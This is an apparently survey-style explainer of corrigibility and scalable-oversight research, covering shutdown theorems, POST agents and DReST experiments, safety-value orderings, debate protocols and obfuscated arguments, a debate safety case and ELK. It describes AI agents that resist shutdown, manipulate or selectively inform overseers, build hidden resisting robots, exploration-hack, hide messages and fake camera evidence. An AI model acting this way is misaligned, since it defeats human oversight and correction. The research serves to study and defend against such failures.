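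An agent usually has to give something up to interfere with its shutdown, which the first theorem does not account for. Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent will do so. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and none tomorrow. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after a day of discovering nothing. Then it prefers 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today followed by immediate shutdown, so it will give up 50 facts to keep running. A less patient agent would give up less, but it would also be worse at any job that requires investment.

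These theorems determine whether an agent will try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, but not how much it can do to that end or how much damage it will do. An agent that emails its operator to ask for another hour may count as trying to prevent a press. Thorstad accepts that many agents would favour preventing shutdown under Thornley's conditions, and asks separately whether this supports the claim that shutdown failures would be catastrophic.

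### Preferences only between lives of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. It proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent counts as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, a POST agent that values finding facts would always choose 5 facts over 4 in lives of equal length, but would choose at random between a short life and a long one, even if the long one contained 5 facts and the short one none.

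Thornley argues that an agent that chooses randomly between lengths of time before shutdown need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths. Whatever it does, it gives some probability, however small, to both early and late shutdown, so it chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths with different probabilities.

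In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much less likely to be shut down early.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

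An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the two options separately for each trajectory length. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length. For the same reason, it would not give up a paperclip to make early shutdown more likely. Thornley calls this unwillingness to give up paperclips to shift probability between lengths *neutrality*.

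Neutrality doesn't follow from POST alone. It also requires that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't spend resources to make one of them more likely. Thornley gives the example of an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel. This condition is plausible for a competent agent, and ordinary training should encourage it, since a robot that bribes a barista for one of two identical coffees wastes its user's money.

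Neutrality leaves many choices open, so Thornley adds further conditions and derives a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up its expected utility for each length of time it might run before shutdown, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose one plan earns 1 dollar today and nothing tomorrow, while an investment earns nothing today and 3 dollars tomorrow. The first plan earns 1 dollar whether shutdown comes early or late, for a total of 2. The investment earns nothing if shutdown comes early and 3 dollars if it comes late, for a total of 3, so the agent invests. It behaves as a person might if she were certain she couldn't change her chance of dying at any moment. She would still save, plan and take care to avoid injury, but she wouldn't pay for anything whose only benefit was a lower chance of dying.

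### Where neutral agents go wrong

That comparison can also make the agent reckless. Thornley describes a money-making agent that can earn 1 dollar by working or 2 by stealing. The chance that it is shut down before it can earn a further 100 dollars is 1 per cent if it works and 99 per cent if it steals. Working therefore earns about 100 dollars on average and stealing about 3. But the agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether it is shut down early or late. Thornley argues that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted. This helps only if the first reckless act does limited damage.

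A neutral agent can also interfere with the button by accident, for instance by building its paperclip factory over it. Several separate off switches would make this unlikely to matter. A harder case arises if surviving after resisting shutdown would show the agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. In the table above, resisting would then give 0 paperclips for early shutdown and 10 for late, while allowing shutdown would give 1 and 3. Neutrality doesn't determine the choice, but if the agent's utilities have the same scale for both lengths, Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4.

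Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to prevent shutdown would be even better evidence of the agent's power, so the agent would prefer feeble attempts, which rarely succeed. He also expects agents to be less sure of human tolerance than of their own power. If so, surviving after allowing shutdown would be better news, because it would suggest that people intend to let the agent keep running. These guesses about what future agents will believe are reasonable, but they don't follow from the theorem.

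Neutral agents also share a failure that Soares and colleagues found in the indifferent agent. In Thornley's example, a coin toss determines an agent's later earnings, and before the toss the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the result is good. Building the robot raises the agent's expected earnings given late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.3 and leaves its earnings given early shutdown at 2, so the agent builds it. Thornley argues that the agent wouldn't give up any earnings to hide the robot, so people would probably notice it.

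The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump. Suppose a POST agent has a short life with 5 paperclips. It may swap this for a long life with 5, and then swap that for a short life with 4, because it has no preference between lives of different lengths. It ends up with something worse than it started with. Critics argue that a competent agent would learn to refuse such swaps, and that enough refusals would amount to a complete ranking.

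Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. After giving up a short life with 5 paperclips, it never accepts a short life with 4. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options govern present choices, but Thornley says an engineer needs to know only whether such an agent is possible. That seems right, but it is harder to know whether a network trained to refuse the second swap would learn a rule about its own history or a general preference for longer lives. This danger arises mostly in training, because a deployed agent should meet few such swaps. Its options all cover the same lengths of life, and Neutrality+ ranks them completely.

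### Training experiments

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce this pattern. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and a button on each grid delayed shutdown. A reward scheme called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) made them repeat the same grid 32 times. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earned

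λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the highest coin total available for the chosen length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, if an agent chose the long life in both of the first two rounds, its reward in the third is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long life again and by about 1.11 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to choose each length half the time. An earlier paper by Thornley and others proved that any policy with the highest expected total reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as many coins as it can at each length.

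Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids, counting rotations and other variants, and tested them on 200 grids with designs not used in training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the choice and tested it on 1,000 more with larger coin values. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths, and is 1 when it chooses between two with equal probability.

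| System | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The DReST grid agents did worse than ordinary agents on the training grids but better on new ones, perhaps because random choice prevents overfitting. The usefulness score doesn't measure the value lost by choosing randomly between lengths. If a short life offers a coin worth 2 and a long life one worth 4, an ordinary agent always collects 4 and a perfect DReST agent averages 3, but both score 1.0. Thornley expects Neutrality+ to prevent this loss in realistic settings, where lengths are uncertain, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested that.

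A more direct test of shutdown used 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer. One option had the higher expected reward but reduced oversight, and the other kept oversight and had a higher reward at each trajectory length. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. The drop is large, but a neutral agent should never choose to influence the overseer, and 47 per cent is close to random choice. The model may have learned to randomize without learning to ignore the probability of shutdown. POST is meant to be the easy part of the proposal, since trainers can observe length exactly, and the step from POST to neutrality still lacks experimental support.

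### Ranking safety above the task

Aran Nayebi keeps the utility function and divides it into parts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. defer to the human;
2. preserve her access to the off switch;
3. tell the truth;
4. have little impact on the world;
5. do the task, for a bounded reward.

The fourth objective uses a version of Attainable Utility Preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing what it could achieve under a range of other goals. The objectives are weighted so that the lower ones together can never outweigh a higher one. If every objective scored 0 or 1, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 would be enough. Because keeping the switch accessible ranks above honesty, the agent would lie if it had to in order to preserve that access.

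Nayebi specifies an agent and proves that it is exactly corrigible in one round of the partially observable off-switch game, where Garber and colleagues had found that the best assistant sometimes acts without asking. The results are consistent because Nayebi's agent values deference for its own sake, above the payoff. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, it would always wait, and the human and assistant would get an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75.

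Another theorem covers many steps and agents that create further agents. It allows each objective to be learned with a mean squared error of ε, and the agent's planning to fall short of the best by ε. The probability of breaking any safety property then stays below a bound, and people still benefit overall. The guarantee degrades gradually with the quality of learning, which none of Soares and colleagues' constructions offered. But the large weights magnify mistakes. With the weights above, misjudging deference by 0.1 changes the total by 1.6, more than the task is worth. A mean squared error of 0.0001 allows errors larger than 0.1 in up to 1 per cent of cases, and as Cross and colleagues showed, an optimizer may seek out those cases. The bound is most useful if the developers measured the error in situations like the ones the agent will bring about.

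Nayebi also proves that if an adversary can modify the agent, no algorithm can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof reduces the halting problem to this question and, like Rice's theorem, applies to arbitrary programs. Over a fixed number of steps, however, random sampling can certify safety in a reasonable time, and a developer can prove the result to an outsider without revealing private details of the system. With sampling, about 300 clean runs give 95 per cent confidence that violations occur in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, but ruling out a rate of one in a billion at the same confidence would take about 3 billion runs.

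### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a model whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. The model would do tasks because those people wanted them done. In *0. CAST*, an overview of the idea, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues that training for corrigibility as one of many desirable properties is probably unwise. In Nayebi's design, the task can't outweigh the off switch as long as the weights and scores are right, whereas Harms would give the agent no separate task to weigh against the off switch.

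Harms also argues that people might be able to correct an almost-corrigible agent, while an agent with almost the right values could do permanent harm. This argument assumes that the almost-corrigible agent's flaw isn't in the part that lets people correct it. A purely corrigible agent would serve a malicious owner as readily as a good one.

Harms has tried to write corrigibility as a formula, starting from the idea that a person has power to the extent that her values shape what happens. He thinks his measure handles the shutdown button better than earlier proposals, but says it almost certainly doesn't capture what he means by corrigibility. Measures of this kind are hard to get right. For example, if a person chooses between two doors, one worth 10 to her and the other 4, a measure based only on how much her choice matters gives her 6 units of power. A machine could raise that to 1,010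 by putting a disaster worth −1,000 behind the second door.

In *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility*, Harms (2024) doubts that anyone should train an AI on such a formula and thinks it more important to find a simple, natural concept that people can point to. Developers would then rely on a model's learned understanding of the word "corrigibility". That could work in practice, but it gives up on a precise statement. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, essentially no experiments had followed from the proposal.

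### Control as a causal diagram

Ryan Carey, who described the faulty robots in the previous section, and Tom Everitt tried to define control without specifying the agent's goal. *Human Control* (2023) represents shutdown as a chain of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

The AI first takes an action D₁, which can influence H, the human's instruction. It then decides whether to obey (D₂). S records whether the AI and any agents it created have shut down, and U is the result for the human. Separating D₂ from S is useful because an agent can obey the instruction while its copies keep running.

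An agent solves the shutdown problem if the human's expected utility is at least zero. Carey and Everitt define a stronger condition, *shutdown instructability*, which roughly requires that the agent obey instructions, that the human remain vigilant, and that shutting down be safe. The human is vigilant if she orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be harmful on average, given what she knows.

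Suppose an AI's plan is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1, and shutdown is worth 0. If the AI tells her which case she is in, she stops the plan in the bad case, and her expected value is 0.9. If it doesn't tell her, the plan's expected value is 0.1, so she lets it run. The AI still solves the problem as defined, because her expected value is non-negative, but one time in ten she suffers a loss that she would have prevented.

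### No agreed definition of manipulation

Concealment of this kind is one part of a wider gap in the formal proposals. Most people agree that a corrigible agent shouldn't manipulate its overseer, but the proposals define manipulation differently, and none covers all of it.

One approach is to name the forbidden acts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* attaches a shutdown instruction to each of the AI's options and requires that blocking the instruction always be worse than some alternative. This condition is exact, but it covers only interference that the model represents as blocking or causing a shutdown. Thornley lists other ways to keep the shutdown button unpressed, including misleading arguments, promises, threats, decoy buttons and hiding behaviour that people would dislike. If trainers penalized each of these, they couldn't tell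 whether the agent had learned to avoid manipulation or only the listed behaviours, or whether its aversion would survive an unusually large temptation.

Defining manipulation by its effect on the chance that the shutdown button is pressed covers all of these methods, but it also counts honest reports as manipulation. An agent makes a press more likely by reporting a dangerous fault in itself, and less likely by correctly explaining that an alarm was false. A truthfulness requirement like Nayebi's permits honest reports but doesn't obviously exclude selective ones. An agent could accurately describe nine successes and omit the one failure that would have changed its overseer's mind.

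A definition of manipulation needs a baseline, meaning the decision the overseer would have made without improper influence. If the baseline is what she would decide with no information from the agent, every useful report counts as manipulation. If it is what she would decide knowing everything the agent knows, any summary does too. The right baseline presumably lies between these, but nobody has found a formula for it that other researchers accept.

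A neutral agent in Thornley's sense won't use resources to keep the shutdown button unpressed, whether by argument or by force, so designers have less need to define which methods count as manipulation. But neutrality doesn't rule out manipulation that takes no extra effort, as when the agent must write a report anyway and a misleading version is just as easy to write.

### The four tests

Thornley's conditions have the clearest terms of any work on corrigibility, because he defines preference by choice and shutdown by the receipt of a specific signal. Nayebi's ordering is just as exact once its five objectives are defined, but two of them, truth and little impact, are difficult to specify. Carey and Everitt's terms are exact relative to a causal diagram, but two modellers could draw different diagrams of the same situation. Harms's central term has no settled definition.

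A reader who doubts that AI is dangerous can still check Thornley's proofs and the counterexamples he found to his own proposal. Judging whether someone has solved the shutdown problem is harder, because his statement of it requires an agent to pursue its goals "competently", and the stealing agent passes or fails depending on how one reads that word.

The proposals differ in how they treat an agent that switches itself off. Such an agent solves Carey and Everitt's basic problem if shutdown is worth 0. It would also satisfy Nayebi's four higher-ranked objectives if nobody had ordered it to keep working, so only the lowest-ranked one, the task reward, would count against it. POST requires preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, which excludes an agent that doesn't care about anything. An agent that always preferred to achieve less would still satisfy POST, so the usefulness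 score is also necessary.

Thornley's proposal is the only one of the four that researchers have turned into a training method and tested on a language model. The grids are tiny and the language model is small, but the proposal makes a falsifiable prediction that a model trained to choose randomly between lengths should also stop spending resources to influence its overseer when the lengths are uncertain. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether such models follow Neutrality+. A result near zero, rather than 47 per cent, would be much stronger evidence than a high neutrality score.

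## Debate as a claim in complexity theory

Designs that let people stop or correct a machine are useful only if people can tell when it has gone wrong, which is difficult when its work is too complicated for anyone to check. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of judging such work accurately enough to train the system that produced it. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, this proposal becomes a precise question about how hard a problem a weak judge can settle correctly after hearing two powerful debaters.

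### The game and the class PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

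Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge has to follow only this line of argument, not compare every destination. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting to Bali, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

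To prove something about the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The questions the judge can settle then depend on how many statements it hears:

| Statements before the verdict | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
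|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can work out alone | P |
| One, by Alice | Those where a "yes" has a proof it can check | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Those where Alice has a claim that survives every objection | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number, in turn | Those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

The last row is their theorem, and its proof is short. Every question in PSPACE can be written as "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …, such that H accepts", where H runs in polynomial time. Alice chooses the "there is" values, Bob chooses the "for every" values, and H is the judge. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains much harder questions than NP, though nobody has proved it.

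Counting primes shows how a judge can check one disputed step instead of a whole argument. Six of the numbers from 1 to 16 are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count, so she splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the count for 13 to 16, and she claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes the last pair, so she has to claim that one of them, such as 15, is prime. The judge has checked four small sums and one number instead of sixteen numbers. Counting the primes among all numbers up to 1,000 bits long would take about 1,000 rounds of debate.

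The example also shows a weakness of the theorem, which guarantees that a perfect debater wins but helps little if nobody can build one. To find the half that contains the lie, Bob has to know the true count for each half. When Irving and colleagues wrote, the fastest known method of counting the primes of up to n bits took about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^500 for 1,000-bit numbers. No honest debater could do that much computation, even though the judge's work is trivial.

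### What the honest debater must compute

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge needs far less time than either debater and asks people only a few questions.

Human judgement is modelled as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in one step. The debaters may consult the oracle freely, because a trained model can predict how people would answer many questions. When the judge consults it, a real person has to answer, so the number of queries the judge makes measures how much human work oversight requires.

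The black box is also why debate uses two debaters. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any question in PSPACE, but it fails in general for computations that consult a black box. Competition between debaters avoids this problem, though it may not be the only way to do so. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) constructs doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for such computations.

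The simplest protocol uses *cross-examination*, in which one side can question a fresh copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Alice writes out every step of her computation. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A false answer must contain a wrong step somewhere, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. If the computation takes T steps and each question to a human has length l, then

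- the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps,
- the judge needs on the order of l log T steps, and
- people answer a constant number of questions, however large T is.

For a computation of a million steps, log T is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, the debater takes 20 million steps and the judge reads 20 times the length of one question.

People don't always give the same answer, so a second theorem lets the oracle answer at random with fixed probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks for a review of the evidence on caffeine and learning. Alice excludes one study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters to assess the study, and Alice wins if roughly three-quarters of them find a clear flaw. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of such debates, and repeating the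 debate raises that figure.

People now have to answer on the order of K² questions, where K measures how much the final result can shift when the oracle's probabilities shift slightly. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 separate judgements all to come out "yes", and each is nearly certain. Lowering every probability by 0.001 lowers the chance of the conclusion by almost 0.1, so K is about 100 and K² is 10,000, far more than the 100 judgements the debate was meant to save. Even with K = 1, the constants in the printed protocol require the judge to collect about 20 million human answers to a single disputed question. The paper also contains a version checked in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants, and recommends trusting those.

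A larger restriction is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. These theorems therefore cover only questions people could settle themselves, given enough patience and a complete transcript.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A shorter debate would let Alice state only the top of her argument and expand whichever part Bob attacks, as in the prime example. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people played games of this kind about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these *obfuscated arguments*.

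Their method is easiest to see in logic. Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks an unrelated statement A whose truth neither debater knows, and claims both "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She can defend each claim in the same way with another unknown statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and nobody knows which.

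Bob may be certain, for other reasons, that F is false, but he knows only that each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the bad one. If he picks one at random, the judge will almost certainly find it correct and award Alice the win. Asking the judge to distrust such arguments doesn't help Bob, because an honest argument with 1,024 steps looks much the same, and a dishonest opponent could say that it, too, has an error somewhere.

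Something similar happens with factoring. Quick tests can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice can still argue that the number is prime by claiming that it has no factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he can't say which unless he can factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to be a problem in practice, since a judge could learn to recognize it, but they thought the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

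They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where a checker who may toss coins can verify a written proof in polynomial time. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. They also pointed out that experts are often rightly confident because of experience with many cases, which they can't turn into such a proof. A model's knowledge may be similar, so debate may never reveal it. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge are looking for other ways to do so.

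### Making the other side find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits the question into subclaims.
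3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these new probabilities bear out what she said about his earlier estimate, and loses if they contradict it.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
5. At the last level, a person judges one small claim, and Alice gains or loses according to whether she called the direction of Bob's error correctly.

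Alice also gets a starting reward when Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Bob responds to the logical trick above by giving F a probability of 0. He gives each of the first two claims a probability of 1/2, each of the next 3/4, and so on, up to 1,023/1,024 for the last claim. His numbers are consistent at every level, so Alice can't expect to gain from the comparisons. If she says at the end that his probability was too low, she wins 1/1,024 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the other. Her average gain is zero, even though Bob doesn't know where the flaw is.

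But Bob could use the same numbers dishonestly against a true argument with 1,024 necessary steps. An honest Alice would know that every step was right but would still win only 1/1,024 at the end. Bob's estimate for the conclusion would be completely wrong, with almost no penalty. The protocol is therefore useful only for arguments that don't depend on every step being right. The precise condition is *ρ-stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

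A chain of 120 necessary steps has ρ = 120, because an error in any one of them breaks the chain. Now suppose the claim is that most of 120 studies support a drug, and 80 of them do. Here ρ = 4, because Bob can overturn the claim only if his doubts add up to 20 of the 80 studies. He therefore has to give at least one of them a 1/4 chance or more of being wrong, and an honest Alice can point to that study and win much more than she could with the chain.

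The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of levels and q the number of subclaims at each. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, whatever Bob does (with exceptions for a small share of questions). And for any strategy of Alice's, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

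(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Only the first half needs stability. When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol turns down true claims, but it doesn't reward false ones.

Bob's computation is only moderately larger than Alice's in theory, but the proven bound on it grows with 2^(3q)/η², which is large in practice. For the margin to be smaller than the reward, 1/η² must exceed roughly ρ^(2d), whereas an argument written out in full has about q^d steps. The protocol therefore saves work only if ρ is less than the square root of q. The 120 drug studies easily meet this condition, but 2^(3q) is then 2^360, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These are upper limits on what Bob needs, and a real estimator might need much less.

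The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its construction needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find Bob some other way. The paper suggests giving Bob several rounds of training for each round Alice gets, so that she always faces a strong opponent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns average rewards, and that the judge may still get an individual debate wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees. It also uses a stronger notion of equilibrium, in which the honest strategy is best whatever the opponent does.

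### Open problems and a safety case

Geoffrey Irving did his part of the prover-estimator work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The work leaves open questions that a theorist could study without any opinion about AI. Could another protocol work without stability? Which kinds of question have stable arguments? How small can Bob's computation be if ρ stays fixed? The paper suggests that arguments may fall into two kinds: mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, and arguments in empirical science, which mostly don't. Debaters could then give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical arguments and use prover-estimator debate for the empirical ones.

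*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of a debate a judge must read to decide correctly, and finds that the number can be very small. It simulates circuits by debates, so a proof that the judge must read many bits for some function would also show that no small circuit computes that function. Finding such proofs is an old open problem and notoriously hard.

The institute's researchers also asked what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote an outline of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. One copy answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another runs experiments for perhaps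 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, which the developers reset after each run. Their argument has four steps:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | No theorem; nobody yet knows how to guarantee it |
| At equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small share of cases | A theorem, if arguments are stable and human judgements are good enough |
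| The error rate stays low in use, because training continues | A bound on total losses, if the training objective is perfect |
| The setting can tolerate that many errors | Judgement about the datacentre and the people using it |

The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues think this is easier to define than scheming, since a developer needs to know only whether the model is passing up large rewards. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on Bob's reluctance to explore.

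The bound behind the third claim comes from Christiano's work on low-stakes settings. If one decision can cause at most D damage, and k decisions pass before retraining, the total loss over T decisions is at most on the order of D·k·√T. With D = 1, k = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 1,000, or 0.1 per decision, and the per-decision bound falls as T grows. The bound is not reassuring if one decision could be catastrophic.

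Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their outline. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally. It argues that engineers in older safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers mostly write theirs to justify a system that already exists.

### Judges, training and disputed questions

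An oracle is an idealized model of a person, since it never tires, never misreads a question and has no prejudices for a debater to exploit. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Asking more people can manage random errors, but not errors that people share. If people reliably accept a certain bad inference, Alice can build her case on it, and the raters will side with her even if Bob points to the exact step. That verdict is still correct in the mathematics, because the oracle's answers define what is correct.

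The theorems also describe the game at equilibrium, which training may not reach. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory. It observes that most work on scalable oversight assumes that people's true preferences are a function that is hard for them to compute but easy for an AI, and that the answers can be certified by proofs of a known kind.

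No such function exists for some questions. Two panels of careful people may disagree about whether a city should ban cars from its centre, even after hearing every argument. An oracle with random answers can represent this disagreement, but the debate then determines only what share of raters would say yes. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements.

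Truthful debaters can also do harm that the verdict doesn't reflect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information in the transcript that it shouldn't. The designers of prover-estimator debate raise the related concern that Alice might hide messages in her choice of subclaims, since many ways of splitting a question are equally correct.

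### The four tests

The debate theorems rest on precise definitions of the judge, the debaters and what each must compute. They leave undefined the oracle, which stands for whatever people would say and is comparable in this respect to the function J of Melo and colleagues. The theorems concern how to extend human judgement, with little human effort, to questions too long for anyone to work through. That is a narrower problem than making a system pursue what people intend, because a system could win every debate honestly and still pursue something else.

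Researchers can check these answers, and have done so. An early version of the prover-estimator theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the mistake, which required no agreement about AI risk.

The definitions exclude trivial solutions unusually well. A judge who rejects everything never accepts a lie, but doesn't meet the requirement that an honest debater can win. A judge who reads the whole argument is always right, but exceeds the limit on questions to people. Outside the mathematics, it is harder to exclude a debater who always claims not to know the answer. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge reward such claims only when the debater can defend them against the other side.

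The theory's relevance to real systems is partly established. In the 2018 paper, a program that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images. According to Buhl and colleagues, later experiments with people and language models found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters can see information the judge can't, but doesn't reliably do so when they all have the same information. The theory is mainly about the second case, where the debaters' only advantage is that they reason better than the judge.

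## Eliciting latent knowledge

Debate can bring out only what a debater can defend to a judge, so it may miss much of what a model knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked how developers could train a model to report such knowledge truthfully when people cannot check the report. This problem is usually called ELK. ARC looks for alignment methods that would work however capable AI becomes.

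### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI is built around a trained *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video that model rates highly.

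The search favors actions whose results look good on camera. One sequence of actions may stop the thief, while another lets him swap the diamond for a convincing fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the video looks the same in all three cases. People could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues think this might fail against a system whose plans are far beyond human understanding. They would also rather not depend on an endless contest with their own AI.

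To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the swap into account. Developers could therefore attach a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

### Two reporters with the same score

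The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, so that any tampering is easy to see. Developers would then hope that the reporter also answers honestly in hard cases.

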